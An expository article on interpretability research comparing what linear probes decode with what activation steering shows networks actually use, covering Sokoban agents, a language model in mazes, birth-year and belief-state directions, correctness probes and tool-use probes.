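The comparison also favored the directional probes. Each of the roughly 107,000 boards in the training data provides 64 examples for a directional probe but only one for a timed probe, which has far more weights to fit. Timing may also be less settled than direction, since an agent could be committed to pushing a box to the right without having determined whether it will do so in four steps or nine. The experiment shows that the directions are much easier to read. Showing that the network plans with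 them requires changing them and finding out how the network builds them.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues changed the plan by steering with the probe's own weights:

g′ = g + w

Here, g is the list of 32 numbers at one square in one layer, and w is the probe's list of weights for one class. Adding w to g raises the probe's score for that class at that square.

They tested this on "agent-shortcut" levels, where a short path and a long path both lead to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. In one level, where the long path begins with a step down, the researchers added the weights for "never" to every square on the short path at every step. They also added the weights for "down" to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto it. The agent then took the long path and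 solved the level.

After four steps, the probes also decoded a different plan, one that followed the long path. This was bound to happen on the edited squares, because the researchers had just added the probe's weights there. The rest of the long path is stronger evidence, because the network had filled in those squares without the researchers editing them.

In a "box-shortcut" level, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The edit is the same, except that it uses the weights from the probe for boxes and puts the direction on the square where the box starts. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size. The table shows success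 rates in per cent. For the random weights, the standard deviation over five probes is in brackets.

| Layer | Agent paths | Agent paths, random weights | Box paths | Box paths, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 | 4.1 (5.4) |

The random weights did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. Presumably some random vectors disturb the squares of the short route enough that the agent avoids it and, in a level with only two routes, takes the long one. Success in these levels is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the raw percentages, especially for boxes in layer 1. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random weights almost never worked there.

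Probe scores are a poor guide to which layer to edit. For boxes, the single-square probes in layers 1 and 3 both score 0.87, but edits succeed 56% of the time in layer 1 and 81% in layer 3. Bush and colleagues found the same mismatch in a version of the agent with nine layers and one run per move. Its box directions were slightly easier to read in layer 8 than in layer 6, yet edits to layer 6 were much more successful.

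Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target first permanently blocks the corridor. The agent made this mistake in every level when it had no extra time to compute before moving, but it solved most of them when it did. Adding one direction to the target square at the entrance, to represent the agent stepping into the corridor, often had the same effect as the extra time. This worked well in layer 2. Editing the direction of the near box instead worked in layer 3 but did no better than random weights in layer 2. The two directional targets seem to matter at different points in the computation, although probes can read both in every layer.

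### The missing test of the coarse target

Bush and colleagues trained probes for the coarse labels but did not steer with them. The closest they came was the "never" part of the shortcut edits, which made the network represent a square as one that the agent won't use again. When they left this part out and added only the directions, success rates fell, much more for agent paths than for box paths. The agent's route thus seems to depend heavily on which squares it represents as off limits, while a box's route seems to depend more on directions.

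This suggests that the network uses something like the coarse property, but it isn't a direct test, because the "never" weights come from a probe that had to distinguish "never" from each of the four directions. They may differ from the weights of a yes-or-no probe. Nobody tried the opposite edit either, which would mark a square as one the agent will visit, without giving a direction, to see whether the agent finds its own way there. The coarse target is decodable, but only the directional one has passed a direct test of causal use.

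### Steering on harder levels

The shortcut levels offer the agent a convenient alternative. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) instead tried to redirect an agent of the same design at arbitrary moments in difficult levels. They considered adding w to g too imprecise for this, because it raises the chosen class's score by the same amount whatever the score was before, and doesn't remove competing classes. Their edit raises the chosen class's score to a set value, unless it is already higher, and sets the other classes' scores to zero.

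They also probed for two less local properties, the box the agent would move next and the target it would fill next. The table gives each probe's F1 score and the percentage of cases in which an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The last column is more lenient and counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked without leading straight into a dead end.

| Target | F1 (%) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
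|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Probes predicted the next box slightly better than the agent's direction, but editing the next-box representation had less effect. Someone choosing by F1 score alone might have picked the next box as a natural, fairly abstract description of the plan, and would have gained almost no control over the agent.

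Here the box directions are the ones that respond to edits, the reverse of what Bush and colleagues found. There are several possible reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled each square with the direction in which the agent leaves it, which had been the harder version to read in the other agent. They also edited only the square where the agent or box currently was, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit. In a shortcut level, by contrast, the edit covers the entire short route. Finally, an agent that is pushing a box may follow the plan for the box, whatever its own arrows indicate.

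A planner might generate several plans and give each a value. Taufeeque and colleagues probed for this broader target but could not find a representation of such values. They remain unsure whether the network compares complete plans.

### Finding the plan in single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then looked for the plan without probes. They inspected the network's channels by hand. A channel is the map of the board formed by taking the same one of the 32 numbers at every square. The network's three layers have 32 channels each, or 96 in total, and the researchers could interpret 75.

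The 59 "path channels" fall into three groups. Twenty track the movement of boxes, and each is strongly active on squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction. Ten do the same for the agent's own movement. The other 29 combine two or more directions, and the researchers describe one of these simply as marking future positions. That is close to the coarse target, so Bush and colleagues were probably right that the agent learns directions, but wrong if they meant that it learns them instead of the simpler property.

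To test whether the path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

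Editing the channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than editing with probes. The success rate was 53.2% for the agent's movement, compared with 20.7% for the probe, and 86.3% for boxes, compared with 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe gives weight both to path channels and to others that merely correlate with them, and conclude that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one. The evidence supports this for the agent's movement. For boxes, the difference is small and the probe's score comes from the earlier study, so the box probe seems to have found much of what the network uses.

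### How arrows grow across the board

Because each path channel has a known meaning, the weights between channels can be interpreted too. These weights form kernels, three-by-three grids of numbers that determine how activity at one square affects its neighbours. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, one kernel passes activity to the next square on the right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Another passes activity to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target, and the plan is complete when the two paths meet. Weaker kernels pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, so that a path can turn.

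Walls produce negative activity, and the same kernels carry it back along the path, which removes the last few arrows and lets an alternative emerge. The researchers tested this by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then drew its path straight through a wall. They also made this edit at moments from 512 levels when part of a plan was about to disappear. The neighbouring arrow stayed in place in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9% for channels that hold short-term ones. Where two paths compete for the same square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other until one wins.

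This is much better evidence that the network indexes its plans by place than the failure of the timed probes. The kernels move activity from square to square, with no obvious role for an ordered list of actions. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. They also used their account to help the agent solve larger levels. It had trained on small boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they reached the boxes. When the researchers strengthened by 20–40% the weights that maintain the plan, the agent could solve some levels as large as 40 by 40.

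The kernels may also explain why the search for a value failed. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner, but it doesn't appear to store their length. When the researchers started the network with two partial paths, each two squares short of completion, it chose the path with a total length of 13 over the one with a total length of 7. A probe for plan length would therefore target a quantity that the network may never compute, even though its behaviour suggests that it does.

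The plan does contain some information about time, however. Some channels are short-term and predict movements up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are long-term and predict those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If the agent will push one box right through a square and later push another down through it, a long-term channel represents the later push until the first is done, and then a short-term channel represents it. The directional targets can't capture this because they record only the next push from each square.

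The network also represents the next action explicitly. Four channels extract it at the agent's position, and four others spread it across the board. Editing the second group changed the action in 99.7% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that a linear probe with only 135 weights, applied to the network's last layer, predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy. So, at least for the first step, the timed probes' poor results do not reflect a general property of such agents. The network is most accurately described as holding a plan organized by location, roughly divided into sooner and later, from which it extracts one action at a time.

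Even this may be specific to Sokoban, where little changes unless the agent moves. In their slides, Bush and colleagues describe a similar agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They found signs that this agent plans differently, working forward from the present over a varying number of steps. Location alone would be a poor index in such a game, because a square that is safe now may be fatal three steps later.

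### A language model in a maze

A DRC agent's memory has the shape of the board, so it is easy to guess where to look for a plan, but a language model has no such layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model received the complete maze as text, with one token per cell, reasoned in writing and then named a single move. The researchers recorded activations just before and just after the reasoning.

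Arghal and colleagues first tried to recover the maze from the model's activations. Their probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the maze. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe, so they infer that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

The design of the probe offers a simpler explanation. For any given activation, a linear probe that takes coordinates as inputs can only divide the maze into a few straight-edged regions, one for each class, and none of these regions can surround another. A maze has walls all the way round, so no linear probe of this form could reproduce it, however the model stored it. The Othello probes avoided this problem by using separate weights for each square, and doing the same here would show whether the encoding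 is really non-linear.

The non-linear probe recovered a blurred map. It found the agent and the goal in most mazes but also marked several neighbouring cells. Its best prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes. Walls were less distinct. The probe's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

This map would meet Harding's Misrepresentation criterion if its errors explained the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the decoded one. But of the moves that were wrong in the decoded maze, between 61% and 87% were right in the real one, depending on the size of the maze. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did. Some of the agreement is probably chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one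 is good.

### Reading the next ten moves

To probe for plans, Arghal and colleagues chose the timed target that had worked badly in Sokoban. They trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the activations all at once, so that it couldn't use its prediction of one move to predict the next. They tried versions with one, two and four layers and counted a prediction of several moves as correct only if every move was right.

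The two-layer version did best overall. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from activations before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The later activations gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, the earlier activations did better, predicting 7.3% of five-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences correctly. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representation from the longer route towards the immediate choice.

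The results for a single move depend heavily on the probe. With a one-layer probe instead of a two-layer one, accuracy was 45.5% before reasoning and 50.6% after, so the improvement from reasoning was 5 percentage points instead of 25, even though the activations were the same. The reversal at five moves is based on few cases, since 7.3% of the 300 test trajectories is about 22. That accuracy is far above random guessing, which would get about one sequence in a thousand right, but a probe could also do much better than random guessing by decoding only roughly where the agent and the goal were and always predicting moves toward the goal.

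An accuracy of 66.5% is low given that, by the end of its reasoning, the model usually gives one move a probability close to 1. The information must be somewhere in the model, so the probe misses a third of the moves because of which activations it reads or how it reads them. Failures on longer sequences are harder to interpret. The model reasons afresh before every move, so its fifth move depends on four more rounds of reasoning that haven't happened yet. If a probe fails to predict that move, it may have missed a plan, or the model may not have planned that far ahead.

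Interventions did not settle whether the model uses any of the information the probes detect. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a small maze, ran the model on both versions and swapped activations between the runs. In 456 attempts, swapping one layer at a time never changed the chosen move. Swapping all layers together always did, but that is little different from swapping the mazes. The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers. Another possibility is that the probes detect traces of the maze that the model doesn't use when it chooses a move.

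The low scores for longer sequences therefore don't show that GPT-OSS-20B plans less than the Sokoban agent. Arghal and colleagues did not probe for a plan laid out by place, such as whether the model will pass through each cell and in which direction. In Sokoban, a probe with 160 weights could predict this for each cell, while a probe with 10,240 weights could barely predict the sequence of moves.

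## Birth years and belief states: testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

In the Sokoban experiments, each target had its own probe and edit. When an edit failed, the network might not have used that property, or the probe might have found a poor direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, separate these two explanations by keeping the target and the activations fixed and changing only the method that fits the direction.

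One of their targets is a person's birth year, read from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They chose birth year because earlier work had found directions that control the birth years Llama 2 gives. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked a larger version of the model when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and it correctly answered 1902. As they added more of a birth-year direction to the activations, the answer moved to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Subtracting the direction moved it to the 1880s. So if a birth-year probe can't steer Llama 2, the probe is probably at fault.

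### Swapping one number between two people

Emneby and colleagues gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Everyone in the data was born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit gives the decade. The model assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and the "expected decade" is the average digit weighted by these probabilities. A value of 2 means the 1920s. The probes read the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

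To test a direction v of length 1, the researchers take two people, a "base" and a "source", and add this to the base's activation:

Δa = (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

The product v · a is the activation's component along v. The edit replaces the base's component with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Suppose the base was born in the 1920s and has a component of 1, while the source was born in the 1980s and has a component of 5. The edit adds 4v to the base's activation. If the model uses this component to determine the birth year, the expected decade should move from about 2 to about 8.

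The intervention loss measures how far the network's output is from that prediction:

L_int = average of ‖ỹ − g(f + δf)‖²

Here f is the original value of the target, δf is the change the edit is meant to make, g gives the correct output for any value, and ỹ is the network's output after the edit. For birth years, the loss is the squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's decade. If the swap in the example moved the expected decade only to 5, the loss for that pair would be (5 − 8)² = 9. If the swap had no effect, the loss would be 36.

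### When an explanation holds at a level

These interchange tests belong to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description of a complicated system is accurate. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat the network and the proposed explanation as two causal models. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable in the explanation. The explanation holds under that alignment if changing a variable in the explanation and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to matching outputs. Since real networks rarely match an explanation perfectly, researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

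One network can have accurate explanations at several levels. A researcher can move to a higher level by leaving out variables, combining several variables into one, or merging values of the same variable, which makes the explanation coarser. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if a network treated all the years in a decade alike, "born in the 1920s" would explain its output better than "born in 1923".

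A swap can fail even when the explanation is correct. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two neurons store the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both. If the base's inputs are false and true, and the source's are both true, swapping in the source's first input should make the answer "true". Copying the source's value for the first neuron leaves the answer at "false", but undoing the rotation before the swap makes it "true". The first swap failed because it used the wrong coordinates.

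Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), introduced in the same paper, learns suitable coordinates. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap. DAS starts with a rotation of the activation space, swaps that many of the rotated dimensions between pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with those the explanation predicts. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay frozen. For birth years, Emneby and colleagues swap a single dimension, so DAS looks for the direction v with the lowest intervention loss. This search does not involve predicting the year from the activation.

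### Beliefs about a hidden state

The second network is a four-layer transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on sequences from an artificial process. The process has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. The network receives only the symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, it needs a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

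Suppose each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time and stays the same at the next step 90% of the time, with the remaining probability split equally among the other symbols or states. An observer who starts with no information and sees the symbol A should assign 0.85 to state A and 0.075 to each of the other two. The chance that the next symbol is also A is then about 67%. Every belief implies an exact prediction, so researchers know what the network should output after any edit.

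Shai and colleagues found that linear probes read the beliefs almost perfectly, but they didn't test whether the network uses the directions the probes found. Emneby and colleagues test this by making the smallest change to the activation that moves the probe's reading to a chosen belief. They try a grid of 496 beliefs from three starting points and compare the network's predictions with those each belief implies.

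### Three directions for the same target

The three methods are ordinary least squares, ridge regression and DAS. Ordinary least squares, the simplest, chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty to this error of λ times the sum of the squared weights, a form of regularisation that discourages large weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. In the table, decoding error is the mean squared error of the probe's predictions or, for DAS, of a linear readout from the directions it found.

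| Target and method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Birth year, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Belief state, unregularised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Belief state, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
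| Belief state, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

The unregularised probes had the best decoding accuracy but were the least effective for steering. On birth years, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. On belief states, their loss was about 100 times that of the other methods.

The unregularised probe's advantage in decoding birth years came from overfitting. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary test on new data would therefore have exposed the problem for birth years, but not for belief states. On unseen sequences, the unregularised belief-state probe had an error of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet steering with the unregularised probe still had almost no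 effect.

Decoding would also have been a poor way to find the direction that steers birth years best. The researchers scaled the years to have a variance of 1, so the DAS direction, with an error of 0.689, accounts for only 31% of the variation. Heinzerling and Inui had seen a milder mismatch for Popper, where the component that best predicted birth years was not the one that moved the answer most consistently.

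DAS predictably has the lowest intervention loss, because it minimises that loss directly on the same data. The ridge result is more informative because the selected birth-year probe lies within 27° of the DAS direction, even though each ridge probe was fitted only to decode and intervention results were used only to select the penalty. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to 90° apart.

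However, the interventions control birth years only partially. The square root of the loss, a typical distance from the source's decade, falls from 3.7 decades without an effective intervention to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Some of this drop could come from erasing the base's birth year without inserting the source's. Because the two people are unrelated, the loss without an intervention is roughly the variance of the source's decade plus the variance of the model's predictions. An edit that made the model predict the average decade for everyone would remove the second variance, which could be almost half the loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't establish that the edits steer the model toward the source's birth year, but steering is the more likely explanation because Heinzerling and Inui's edits moved answers both earlier and later.

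### Why the best decoder can be inert

To see what went wrong, we can describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let z_j be the component of example j along one direction and f_j the target, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

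Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of examples, n, we get

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component. With λ = 0, this is the unregularised weight. A small covariance can then produce a large weight if the variance is smaller still.

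Even if a direction has nothing to do with the target, their covariance in a sample of n examples will typically be about the product of their standard deviations divided by √n. If n = 8,000, the target has a variance of 1, and a noise direction has a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01), the typical covariance is 0.01/√8,000, or about 0.00011. The table compares this noise direction with a direction that the network uses. The penalty is λ = 800, which adds 0.1 to each variance.

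| | Used direction | Noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with target | 0.8 | 0.00011 |
| Weight without penalty | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | 0.00011 / 0.0001 = 1.1 |
| Weight with penalty | 0.8 / 4.1 ≈ 0.195 | 0.00011 / 0.1001 ≈ 0.001 |

Without the penalty, the probe points about 80° away from the used direction. Suppose the base and the source differ by 4 along the used direction and hardly at all along the noise direction. Swapping along the probe's direction then moves the used component by only 0.13, or 3% of the difference. It also moves the noise component by 0.7, which is 70 times its standard deviation, but this has no effect because the network ignores that component. With the penalty, the angle falls to about 0.3° and the swap moves the used component by almost the full 4.

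The noise direction hardly hurts decoding, because the component along it varies so little that a large weight still adds little to the prediction. On the examples used for fitting, it even lowers the average squared error by about 1/8,000, which is negligible for one direction but adds up over thousands.

The results for Llama-2-7B fit this account. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The unregularised probe put most of its weight on components that barely affected the output when swapped one at a time. A combination of them might still have had an effect, so Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 components with the most weight and found no direction that changed the predicted decade.

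Sampling noise can't explain the belief-state result, because the data contain every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave the source of its covariance open. It could plausibly be rounding error, since the activations come from a normalisation layer that subtracts the mean, which leaves one direction with no real variation. If so, dropping that direction before fitting would be an obvious precaution, but it might not be enough, because DAS also found nothing effective among the seven components with the most weight.

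As the penalty λ grows, the error on the fitted data only rises, but the intervention loss falls and then rises again, so a larger penalty is not always better. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention loss. As λ grows, each weight also becomes proportional to the covariance with the target, so the probe doesn't simply point where the activations vary most. In Llama-2-7B, the selected direction has a variance of 3.83 and contains little of the top component, whose variance is 25,570. Their derivation shows why unregularised probes go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds what the network uses. If the network relied on a direction with very little variance, the penalty would suppress that too.

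### Steering at the wrong level

A direction that steers the output may still represent something broader than its label. Heinzerling and Inui also tested whether editing one numerical property changed the model's answers about others, such as a town's population or elevation. They measured the correlation between the size of the edit and the number the model gave. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the property they meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In Llama-2-13B, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58.

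Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent small and large numbers in a shared way, then convert them into years or metres depending on the question. If so, a "birth-year" direction in Llama-2-7B could partly represent larger numbers in general. Emneby and colleagues' intervention loss can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only birth decades. Applying the same swap to questions about other quantities would help distinguish them.

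The target can also be too abstract. In another experiment with DAS, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The researchers concluded that BERT had stored the two words side by side and not the relation between them. Swapping a subspace for "the first word entails the second" changed the answer as predicted in 100% of cases. On its own, this suggests that BERT represents the relation, but the researchers could split the subspace into parts that encode the identity of each word, with an accuracy of 97–98%.

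Geiger and colleagues found that DAS can find effective directions even in an untrained network if the hidden layer is orders of magnitude larger than the input. In small random networks, it could not raise the accuracy of swaps. A random network is therefore as useful a baseline for DAS as for a probe.

### Probes restricted to directions with an effect

Emneby and colleagues' derivation covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, but most probes are classifiers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trained classifiers for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four language models. They then measured how much an edit along a direction v raises the probability of words that express the concept. For a small edit,

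change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the model's scores for the next token. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The correlation and the standard deviations σ both weight each token by its current probability.

Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) the capacity. It measures how strongly movement along v affects the output, whether or not it promotes the right words. They call the correlation the alignment, which shows whether the edit favours the concept's words over others. The responsiveness, σ(r), doesn't depend on the direction. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001. Even an excellent direction therefore has little effect in a context where the concept would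 be out of place.

Capacity was concentrated in few of the several thousand directions, with a median effective number of 23 to 47, depending on the model. Shafran and Geva therefore built "causal probes", linear classifiers that can use only the directions with the highest average capacity. With 128 directions, median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering, scored on both fluency and how well the text expresses the concept, improved by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

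Causal probes avoid one weakness of ridge regression because they can keep a direction along which activations vary little, as long as it affects the output. But steering with them often worked only about as well as steering with a simpler method, the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

No fixed direction works equally well everywhere. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts, the cosine similarity between those directions was below 0.2 for most models. In their example text, "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a direction for "green" at the word "green" had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as adding it at the last word, where the direction was poorly aligned. An edit may therefore fail because of where the researcher applied it, even if the direction is useful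 elsewhere.

### Correctness and seven failed directions

Correctness is a much broader target for a probe than a birth year. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first posted in July 2026, Kirin (2026) looked for correctness in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times.

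Kirin read the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer. A linear probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. The probe may partly detect how hard a question is. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that used confidence and simple features of the question matched the activations, both with an AUROC of 0.68. But difficulty can't fully explain the probe's predictions, because when the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

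Kirin then tried to make the model answer correctly more often by adding a direction to its activations, and chose the direction in seven ways:

- the weights of a probe
- a version of the probe's direction rescaled to the size of the activations
- the difference between the mean activations of successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- the outputs of three small trained modules, one derived from a classifier, one trained to raise the score of the correct answer, and one trained by reinforcement learning

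None of these consistently improved the answers. The module trained by reinforcement learning reached 47.9% on 12 new tasks, compared with 45.8% for a random direction and 43.8% without steering.

These tests were too weak to show that steering towards correctness is impossible. Most used between 6 and 12 tasks. The edits were also very small, and Kirin suggests they may have been too small to work. The directions came from older probes rather than the one that predicted correctness before the answer.

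The target is also open to doubt, because changing "this answer will be wrong" to "this answer will be right" doesn't determine what the answer should be, whereas changing a birth year from the 1920s to the 1980s implies a definite output. In the formula for the intervention loss, g would have to supply the solution to each question. A fixed direction could help only indirectly, such as by making the model reason more carefully.

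Kirin also trained a probe to predict a more specific target, whether the model would choose true, false or unknown. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own choice only 17.4% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the correct option even when the model went on to choose another. The closest steering attempt was the module trained to raise the correct answer's score. It did so when Kirin supplied the preceding text, but had no effect on 8 tasks in which the model wrote the text itself.

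### When failure counts against the level

If Emneby and colleagues had tried only the unregularised probe, they might have concluded that Llama-2-7B doesn't use a person's birth year. The intervention failed because the probe had found a poor direction, not because birth year was the wrong level of abstraction. It therefore makes sense to try finding a better direction, using stronger penalties or DAS, before giving up on a target.

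Failure is better evidence against the target if this search also fails and the same search succeeds for a different target in the same network. One of the original DAS experiments comes close to this. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. A network could solve this task by first working out whether each pair matches, or by carrying the first object's identity forward and making all the comparisons at the end.

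Swapping "the first pair matches" in the first layer changed the output as predicted up to 99% of the time. Swapping the first object's identity did so at most 55% of the time in any layer, where chance is 50%, so object identity looks like the wrong level for describing what this network computes. By the third layer, however, swapping "the first pair matches" also had the predicted effect only 50% of the time, and a researcher who tested only that layer would have rejected the right target.

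## Tool use: needing a tool and calling one

Many language models can use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, while answering a question. The model starts a call by producing a special token, and an outside program runs the tool and returns the result. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the model needs a tool and one to predict whether it will call one. Both targets are yes-or-no questions, so they are equally fine-grained, but they lie at different points on the path from input to action. Need depends on the question and the model's abilities, while the call is the action itself.

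### When a model needs a tool

Earlier studies usually relied on people or a strong language model to decide which questions need a tool. Cheng and colleagues define need separately for each model. The model answers a question ten times without the tool, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If it gets at least one answer wrong, it counts as needing the tool for that question.

This definition is strict, and its labels are noisy. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Two questions that are equally hard for the model can therefore get different labels, which limits how well any probe can do. The labels also depend on the number of attempts: Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is labeled as needing a calculator for 10.2% of the arithmetic problems with 5 attempts and 16.3% with 15.

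The researchers then offered four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The mismatch is the share of questions on which a model called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model and questions | Needs the tool | Calls it when needed | Calls it when not needed | Mismatch |
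|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.5 | 76 | 45 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9 | 30 | 15 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 40.6 | 26 | 14 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 52.1 | 25 | 31 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 26.3 | 32 | 18 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 31.3 | 40 | 34 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 27.9 | 43 | 21 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 27.2 | 26 | 17 | 32.8 |

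On arithmetic problems, mismatch ranged from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. On factual questions, the range was narrower, from 30.8% to 41.8%. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B erred mostly by making calls it didn't need, while the two Llama models erred mostly by not making calls they needed. In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so behaviour follows need to some extent. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B, which used the calculator more often for problems it could solve alone.

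The mismatch counts unnecessary and missed tool calls equally, although an unnecessary call wastes only time and money, while a missed one can lead to a wrong answer. But a missed call is often harmless, because a model that fails once in ten attempts without the tool will usually answer correctly.

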